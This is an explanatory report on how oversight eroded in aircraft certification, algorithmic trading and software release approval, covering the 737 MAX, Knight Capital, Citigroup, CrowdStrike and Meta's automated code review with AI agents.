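The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. It initially delegated about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety documents related to MCAS, but it delegated that to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

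The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's aircraft, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and it saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing that work. It said that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved, and it believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

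### The two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The sensor's false readings activated MCAS more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the flight. They also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays incorrect, so the crew had to work out which problem to deal with first. MCAS had activated in the same way on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely.

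Boeing intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors' readings differed, but a software error left the alert inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing reported the problem to its supplier in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without naming MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. Four months later, a false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 led MCAS to activate four times. The revised procedure was not enough to prevent another accident. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, responded as Boeing had assumed.

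### How far the case fits gradual erosion

Several decisions were easier to defend individually but dangerous in combination. Removing MCAS from the manual made a false activation harder to recognise, and increasing its authority reduced the time pilots had to respond. Each group relied on protections that others were weakening, as in Rasmussen's point about separate departments. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

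FAA staff raised the concern that the cumulative effect of the many differences from the previous 737 might require more training than Boeing planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this in its earlier projects and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer on 26 January 2016, two months before MCAS gained its larger authority.

Senior managers approved the increase in MCAS's authority from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a single meeting, and they could have asked for a new safety assessment. The FAA's delegation of its work to Boeing is a better example of gradual erosion of oversight, since the agency gave up its remaining checks over the course of the project.

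Boeing made some of these choices deliberately. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, its employees discussed how MCAS might threaten that goal and decided to use the name internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim function. In their notes, they warned that emphasising its novelty could bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

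Boeing disputes that it concealed MCAS, saying it repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, acknowledges that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting. Even so, the notes are strong evidence that cost influenced how Boeing described the change. This problem differs from a system growing unnoticed. A review triggered by novelty will fail if the people proposing a change have a reason to make it sound familiar.

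In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against MCAS, another engineer asked about false sensor readings. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that other systems would respond to a faulty sensor and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned for this. Boeing says its experts and pilots believed crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques.

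The crashes also had a simpler engineering cause, MCAS's reliance on one sensor. If MCAS had compared the plane's two sensors, its increased authority would probably not have caused either accident. The reliance on one sensor did not result from the increase in authority, though the increase made it far more dangerous.

### What the redesign limited and what it returned to pilots

Boeing had already used a more restrained MCAS on the KC-46 military tanker, so its engineers did not regard the MAX version as new. But a direct comparison would have shown how many of the tanker's limits they had left out.

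| Feature | KC-46 tanker | MAX before the crashes | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One per flight | Two, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated action | One movement per activation | Could repeat while the reading stayed high | One activation until the angle of attack returns to low |
| Stabiliser movement | Limited power to lower the nose | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
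| Pilot's response | Pull back on the column to switch it off | Carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure | The column alone gives enough control |

The redesign let pilots control the nose with the column again, even after a false activation. Pilots also gained information they had lacked, through a sensor-disagreement alert that now works on every MAX, eight procedures that Boeing added or revised, and simulator training that the FAA required. The two flight computers now monitor each other for false stabiliser commands. The FAA retained sole authority to approve the MCAS changes.

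In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel found the new design safe but left some work for later, including clarifying the priority of the alert that warns of conflicting airspeeds. The most important change was the FAA's requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

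## Algorithmic trading and the loss of time to intervene

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least part of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. People still choose the overall trade, set the limits and have the authority to cancel, but a faulty program can complete thousands of trades before anyone works out what is wrong. Financial regulators now require automatic limits as well as human monitoring because they decided they could not rely on traders to react quickly enough. They reached this view some years before the FAA reached a similar one about 737 MAX crews.

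### How traders lost the time to intervene

Electronic routing sped up the delivery of orders from brokers to the market. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders electronically to the post where specialists traded each stock, so floor brokers no longer had to carry them there. Modern routers also choose the exchange, split the order and resend any unfilled part.

Automated quoting removed the person who updated prices. Until 2003, staff on the New York Stock Exchange floor published the best quotes by hand. A quote is a standing offer to buy or sell, so a program that revises quotes determines what its firm may trade.

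Execution algorithms let one human decision cover thousands of trades. The trader enters a large "parent" order, and the algorithm slices it into "child" orders. One common type, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, spreads these through the day, sending more when trading is usually heavier. The slower pace leaves time to cancel the rest of the order, but nobody reviews each child order.

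Many firms still have a trader authorise orders before they go out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) counts this as algorithmic trading anyway, because a program has set part of the order. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), studied races between trading firms to react to the same news on the London Stock Exchange. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, at least 25,000 times shorter than that human reaction. Nobody could approve orders one by one at such speeds. In the accidents below, however, people lost far more time finding out that something was wrong.

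### The Flash Crash: a selling rule that ignored price

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, says such a sale usually takes five hours.

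The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the speed to the selling algorithm's rule, which aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a calm market this rule is cautious, because the seller never makes up much of the trading. But that afternoon, high-frequency trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even as other buyers were withdrawing.

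By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency firms then traded 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because pending orders threatened to set off a chain of further sales outside a permitted price range.

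The pause let firms enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010) says it led to the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and one event cannot prove it. But the futures industry association FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause. The selling algorithm ran until 2:51, when the market was already rising, so its selling alone cannot explain the crash.

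CME Group defended the fund in a response reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), arguing that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it ran. However, the rule was designed to produce a share below 9 percent, and volume in that half-hour was ten times the average. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive sell orders in the same market that day, which is another reason not to blame one algorithm.

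The disruption also spread to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. The fund made a single decision to use an algorithm with no price limit, and many separate firms had automated their own trading in ways that made that decision more dangerous. No single organisation had gradually dismantled its oversight.

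### Knight Capital: old code on the eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, SMARS, traded shares for 45 minutes while unable to tell when an order was complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the fault back nine years.

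| Date | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers | The old code could still run |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was full, and did not retest the function | Power Peg would now keep trading indefinitely |
| July 2012 | Knight reused Power Peg's flag, the setting that switched it on, for a new function | The same flag could start either function |
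| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers | The eighth server still ran Power Peg |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them |
| 1 August, 9:30 am | The market opened | The eighth server began sending unwanted orders |

Leaving unused code in place, moving a counter and reusing a flag were all convenient, and none caused trouble at the time. The flag's effect, like that of the shared knob on the Air Inter A320, depended on a state the user could easily miss. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The emails gave staff a chance to find the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

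SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for shutting down SMARS when it malfunctioned, so the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

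Copying the code correctly to the eighth server would have prevented the loss. The SEC (2013) found that a simple double-check could have averted it, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have exposed the fault. Knight had another warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case.

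### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the mistake created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs what followed. Because a price feed was down, the field that the trader used to check the basket's value multiplied the number of units by minus one. It displayed "-58,000,000", which looked right. At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest reported soft blocks, and one click dismissed them all. A final box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about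 $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The pop-up's warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. After a smaller incident in 2020, another trader had explained that the pop-up appeared frequently, so people may have got used to dismissing it.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
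| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic limits suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The automatic limits stopped $411 billion of the orders, or 93 percent of the basket. The VWAP algorithm also spread the remaining orders over the rest of the day, so Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket. That was still 24 times the intended amount, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes.

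The monitoring teams did much worse than the limits. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members phoned other desks and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

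Citigroup had weakened some of its controls in the two years before the 2022 incident. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a share from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the incident, although the old one would have suspended more orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's regulator of banks' financial soundness, describes similar problems elsewhere in the firm. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed a limit in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, but the traders did not know they needed approval.

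In January 2021 Citigroup removed some checks from its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug disabled three other controls at the same time, including one that blocked duplicate orders. Four months later the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for half an hour. Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect these orders because the disabled control could no longer raise an alert. Citigroup had not tested whether the remaining checks still worked, although removing a duplicate check is a reasonable way to simplify a system.

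Gradual erosion does not explain the most important gap in Citigroup's controls in 2022. The New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the London desk had never had one. The FCA found that such a block would have stopped the entire 2022 basket. Citigroup could have found the gap by comparing London's controls with New York's, but not by comparing them with London's own earlier versions.

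Citigroup also had plenty of warning. An internal audit in August 2020 found that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. Two other audits of the trading business involved in the 2022 incident rated 79 percent of the tested controls effective in 2018 but 61 percent in 2020, though the later audit covered more controls. The PRA repeatedly criticised the firm's controls but acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors found. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

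### Why faster reactions would not have been enough

The speeds below are averages calculated from the official figures, except the Flash Crash speed, which covers the 14 seconds before the pause.

| Incident | Speed | Time to stop | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 1,900 contracts a second | 13 minutes | The exchange's automatic pause, though the algorithm later resumed selling |
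| Knight, 2012 | 1,500 trades a second | 45 minutes | Knight's staff |
| Citigroup, May 2021 | 600 orders a second | 30 minutes | Citigroup's IT staff, after the exchange noticed |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | $1.7 million of sales a second | 14 minutes | The trader who made the mistake |

If Knight's staff had stopped the SMARS router within the four seconds that Boeing allowed MAX pilots, the router would have made about 6,000 unwanted trades, but Knight would have lost only about $700,000 at the average rate. People could have reacted fast enough to prevent nearly all of the damage, but Knight's staff lacked a quick way to recognise the fault and permission to shut the router down before they understood what was wrong.

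Citigroup's 2021 incident also shows how long it can take to stop a problem after someone notices it. The exchange spotted the abnormal orders at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped them by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, the router sent about 650,000 orders in those 18 minutes, roughly 60 percent of the total. In 2022 the trader realised at 09:07 that something was wrong, but needed several attempts to cancel the basket and succeeded only at 09:10:30.

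### Controls that stop a bad trade

Since 2011 the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with access to US markets to check orders before they reach an exchange. Automatic controls must block orders with the wrong price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a set credit or capital limit. Knight broke the rule in 2012 because it checked customer orders when they arrived but did not properly check the orders SMARS sent out.

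In the EU, detailed standards known as RTS 6 impose similar duties. ESMA expects firms to apply their size limits to parent orders as well as child orders, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. This last check targets the kind of endless loop that ruined Knight. Exchanges add their own protections in case a firm's controls fail.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does | Main weakness |
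|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | An order exceeds a firm limit | Keeps the order from reaching the market | The firm may set the limit too high |
| Soft block | An order exceeds a lower limit | Asks the trader to confirm | The trader may confirm without reading |
| Price band | A share's price reaches the edge of a permitted range | Prevents trades outside the range and may pause trading | Mistaken trades inside the range continue |
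| Market-wide halt | A share index falls by a set percentage | Stops trading in all shares | A firm can lose a fortune without moving the index enough |
| Kill switch | A person or program activates it | Cancels all of a firm's open orders | It cannot undo completed trades |

US exchanges proposed five-minute pauses for individual shares within weeks of the Flash Crash, according to the SEC, and later replaced them with price bands. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Human traders can use the pause to look for an error.

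Market-wide halts are for much larger falls. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7 or 13 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. A 20 percent fall closes the market until the next day. Exchanges used the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020. The rule in force in 2010 did not help during the Flash Crash because, after 2:30 pm, it did not stop trading even for a 10 percent fall in the Dow.

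RTS 6 requires every algorithmic trading firm to have a kill switch and to generate monitoring alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average speed, a firm could make about 7,400 trades in those five seconds. Such an alert would have been much better than the 97 emails that went unread at Knight, but it cannot replace a hard block.

### Controls that look for accumulated change

A hard block tests each order against a limit but cannot detect that the limit itself has tripled since 2015, so firms have to catch such changes through testing and periodic review. Under RTS 6, firms must test an algorithm before its first use and again after each "material change". They must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Every year they must assess their algorithms, controls and approval process, and senior management must approve the result.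 Rule 15c3-5 likewise requires an annual review and a certificate signed by the chief executive.

The phrase "material change" creates a loophole, since a firm can make many small changes without triggering a test. ESMA warns that small recalibrations could "accumulate over time" into a material change that nobody has tested. It raises this risk both for algorithms in general and for those that use AI. It recommends that firms consider retesting after changing risk thresholds or alert triggers, which would cover Citigroup's move from 5 to 15 percent. But it does not tell firms which earlier version to compare against or how much total change is too much.

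Annual reviews can also miss the problems they are meant to find. Before Rule 15c3-5 took effect, Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule's requirements. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

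Citigroup reviewed its main trading limits every year and required staff to justify each value. An outside review later found that the 2021 exercise had missed a wrongly documented limit and that there was not always evidence that anyone had challenged the justifications. Citigroup tested its systems separately and never followed a trade through all of them. An end-to-end test might have shown how a $444 billion basket could pass from one system to the next.

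### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review. Most had a clear definition of a material change. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. These practices address the loophole, though the senior manager may still compare each change only with the previous version.

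The weaknesses were mostly in documentation and scrutiny. Some firms had out-of-date policies or had not written down what counted as a material change, and some gave their boards no information about new releases. Compliance staff at some firms understood too little about the algorithms to question them effectively. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA does not say how many firms had each problem, and its findings from ten specialist traders may not apply to large banks like Citigroup. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress.

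The 2022 crash in Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to carry out a wider review in 2024. They found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but how firms set and managed them varied and was "not always robust". ESMA's non-binding guidance of February 2026 addresses several of the failures at Citigroup. Under the guidance, traders should not be able to override a hard block or evade it by splitting up an order. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order details, and repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. Firms should also record how often each control is triggered, which would help them spot a limit that has become too loose or a warning that appears too often.

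### Cheaper trading and the price of speed

Automation also made trading cheaper. The best-known evidence comes from *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011). The New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes in 2003 for different groups of shares at different times, and the study compared shares that already had automated quotes with shares that did not. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, a cost investors pay whenever they trade. The effect was clear for large companies but not for small ones.

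This is much stronger evidence than a general fall in costs over the same years, which could have had many causes. It also means that returning to manual quoting would cost pension funds and other ordinary investors money on every trade.

However, these benefits may not extend to the fastest trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that races between high-speed firms accounted for about a fifth of trading volume in the London shares they studied. They calculated that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent. Exchanges could do this by collecting orders for a tiny fraction of a second and processing them together. Investors might then trade more cheaply, but the delay would still be far too short for a person to check an order, so firms would need hard blocks as much as before.

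## Automatic approval in software releases

Knight Capital's $460 million loss began with a software release that nobody double-checked. To prevent such mistakes, companies traditionally had people approve each change before release. Many now approve some changes automatically, based on tests, risk scores or AI reviews, and rely on monitoring to catch the mistakes that get through. This can be safer than approving them in a rushed meeting, but a company may keep exempting a type of change from human review long after that type has become dangerous.

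### One change under six systems of approval

Imagine an online shop whose checkout sometimes fails because a bank is slow to respond. A programmer adds a few lines of code that send the payment again after five seconds. But if the first payment did go through, the customer pays twice. The table shows how this change would move through six approval systems. A company may use several of them at once.

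| System | Who or what can refuse the change | Evidence available | How the double charge could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval board | Managers from outside the team | A form describing the change and its risks | The form says the change makes payments more reliable |
| Peer review | Another programmer | The changed lines and the author's explanation | The reviewer doesn't know how the bank treats repeated payments |
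| Automated tests | A program that blocks the release if a test fails | Results of tests that people wrote earlier | No test simulates a slow bank |
| Continuous deployment | The tests before release, and monitoring software after it | Error rates among real users | Fewer payments fail, so the change looks like a success |
| Automatic merging of dependency updates | The tests, and a rule about which updates qualify | The version number and the test results | The flaw arrives in an update labelled as a bug fix |
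| AI review | A model, often with a person who makes the final decision | The changed lines, and anything else the model looks up | The reviewing model makes the same assumption as the model that wrote the code |

Under continuous deployment, every change that passes its tests goes to users without anyone deciding to release it. Programs also rely on dependencies, which are outside software such as a library that handles payments. Tools like Dependabot and Renovate propose an update when a new version of a dependency appears, and a team can let them merge it into its own code if the tests pass.

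### What surveys found about approval boards

Approval boards suited a time when releases were large and rare. According to O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, smaller changes were the exception and "flowed under the bar". Modern teams break big changes into small steps, which are easier to test and undo. However, a large change can go through as twenty small ones, none of which a board would have reviewed.

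The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA, a research programme now run by Google. DORA surveys people who build and run software, asking whether an outside body, such as a board, must approve changes before release and whether the team relies on peer review. It compares the answers with how quickly changes reach users, how often teams release, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail.

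In its 2019 report, DORA found that heavy approval processes outside the team were associated with worse overall performance, and found no evidence that more formal processes were associated with fewer failed changes. It attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to combine changes into larger, riskier releases. It recommends peer review within the team, backed by automated tests and monitoring, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

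The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on the same research programme, reported a similar result. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes it alongside a finding from the FCA. Boards at the financial firms the regulator studied approved over 90 percent of major changes, and some rejected none in 2019. This suggests the boards were a weak check, though programmers may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will see it.

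A survey can show that slow approval and poor performance tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. For example, a company may have set up its approval board because its systems kept failing. The surveys also rely on respondents' reports about their own teams. The share of changes that fail counts a brief glitch and a day-long outage equally, so it could miss the benefit of a board that prevented one disaster every few years. Still, if boards caught many ordinary faults, these surveys would probably have shown some sign of it.

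*The New Change Management*, a separate survey by Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, but that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. This is evidence against making a distant board examine every change, but it does not show that companies can safely do without human review.

### How a low-risk route gains power

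A company that no longer reviews every change often uses the type of change to decide which ones can skip review. Suppose an online shop lets staff edit its settings file without review because the settings control only colours and wording. A year later, one team adds a setting for discounts and another adds one for choosing the payment provider. Both teams' code goes through review, but nobody revisits the rule that lets staff edit settings without it. A typing error in that file can now make products free or stop every payment.

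A cautious team may automatically merge only updates that the library's author has labelled as bug fixes, but the label describes the author's intention and does not limit what the new code can do. A library that once formatted dates may now handle passwords, and its updates are still merged automatically. Automatic merging does deliver security fixes quickly. Some teams wait a few days before merging so that other users can find faults first.

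### CrowdStrike's two release routes

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor.

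| | Sensor software | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Adds lasting capabilities | Tells the sensor how to spot new kinds of attack |
| Testing | Automated and manual tests of each release | A stress test for each new type of content, then an automatic validator for each update |
| Rollout | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then all customers | No staged rollout |
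| Customer's control | Could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable control |

There was a good reason for the faster route, since attackers don't wait for a staged rollout. CrowdStrike also classed the content as configuration data rather than code. But the sensor acted on that data, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how one did:

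1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. The tests used a "wildcard", which accepts any value, for the 21st input. The sensor therefore never looked for the missing value.
3. CrowdStrike released four content updates of this type in March and April. They also used the wildcard, and they worked.
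4. On 19 July a new update required a specific value for the 21st input. The validator expected 21 inputs and let the update through. Sensors tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computers crashed.

CrowdStrike says it released the July update based on the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. Microsoft's certification programme tested each sensor version with the content files available at the time, so it did not cover new content that CrowdStrike sent afterwards.

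The CrowdStrike case only partly fits the pattern of a release route that gains power. The February release expanded what content updates could make the sensor do, and CrowdStrike kept sending them by the fast route. But the lack of staged rollout was a weakness of the route itself, and a simple check on the number of inputs would have prevented the crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 percent of Windows sensors were online again.

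The company then added the missing checks to both the sensor and the tools that build it. It now tests every content update, not just the first of its type. Each update goes to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike monitors each step for a period and rolls the update back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. The faulty update crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, so a canary group would probably have revealed the problem quickly.

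### Checks that work after release

Staged rollout limits how many people a bad change can reach. If the online shop handles 100,000 payments a day and gives a new version to 1 percent of customers, a fault that stops every payment in the new version will block about 1,000 a day instead of 100,000. Automatic rollback, which Knight's staff lacked, then restores the previous version once errors pass a set limit, without waiting for a person to find the cause.

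Both methods depend on the fault appearing while a person or program is monitoring for it. Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day in November 2026. According to the company's account, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, a fix shipped in July contained a bug that locked up servers only under a certain type of load. The bug had been in production worldwide for more than three months, so a rollout lasting several days could easily have missed it. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, likewise describes it as a routine change that existing safeguards failed to catch.

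An error budget deals with harm that builds up over several releases. The team sets a reliability target, and the budget is the number of failures that target allows. Suppose the shop promises that 99.9 percent of payment requests will succeed over 30 days. If it receives a million requests in that time, up to 1,000 can fail.

| Release | Failures it causes | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 |
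| B | 250 | 450 |
| C | 400 | 50 |
| D | 150 | −100 |

After release D, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until older failures drop out of the 30-day period. It would normally still release urgent fixes. Each of the four releases used less than half the budget, so a manager who judged them separately might have approved them all.

How well an error budget works depends on its target and its definition of failure. Lowering the target from 99.9 to 99.8 percent doubles the number of failures allowed. The flawed payment code would use none of the budget, because a customer who pays twice has made two successful payments. The flaw would even leave more of the budget for other releases, because it would reduce the number of failed requests.

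### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta has published unusually detailed figures on approving code changes automatically. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per programmer rose by 51 percent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per programmer. The share of changes reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell.

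Meta's response was a system called RADAR. For routine jobs such as deleting unused code, programmers give an AI agent a saved set of instructions, known as a runbook. The resulting change can reach Meta's main code without human review if it passes these steps:

1. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must seldom have reversed or rejected its changes.
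2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that comes under financial reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model scores the risk. The change must be among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if the runbook is on an approved list.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

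A change that fails any of the automatic checks goes to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for code that people submit themselves, and only the safest 5 percent of those changes qualify for automatic approval.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed about 331,000 of them. Programmers later reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of this difference could come from selection, since RADAR takes the easy cases, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. In an example they give, the risk model flags 10 percent of changes, including 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The remaining changes would then cause incidents at about one thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, even if both groups received the same review.

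The study does offer some support for the view that human review of these changes was catching little. Experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a human would have missed them too. Median review time was also 35 percent lower than for changes that people reviewed. (The study's other speed figure, a reduction of "over 330%", is impossible, because a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent.)

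Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe, but they publish no separate incident rates for before and after, only totals that mix the riskier changes admitted by the new threshold with the earlier, safer ones. They suggest that a company can start with a cautious threshold and loosen it as its confidence grows. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers reasoned in much the same way about the O-rings, although Meta has far more data and can block a runbook that causes an incident.

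A percentile is also a poor fixed reference, because if AI agents make the typical change riskier, "the safest half" becomes riskier too, unless Meta keeps scoring new changes against an old sample. Meta originally built the risk model to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when most releases stop, and it now supports about 20 features. One part of the company has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer.

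### AI review of AI-written code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a similar backlog. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer tripled in a year, and many pull requests (proposed changes) were getting "skims rather than deep reads". A team of AI agents now reviews nearly all of them, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent.

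This shows that the agents find more to comment on than busy colleagues did, but it doesn't show what share of harmful changes they stop. A model reviewing another model's work may share its blind spots. Anthropic still tells customers to require approval from a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the code. As agents write more, that person has more to approve. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, an Anthropic employee said that one internal agent was landing 65 percent of the product engineering team's pull requests. In November 2026 the company launched Claude Ship, another set of reviewing agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as a response to the backlog of code awaiting review.

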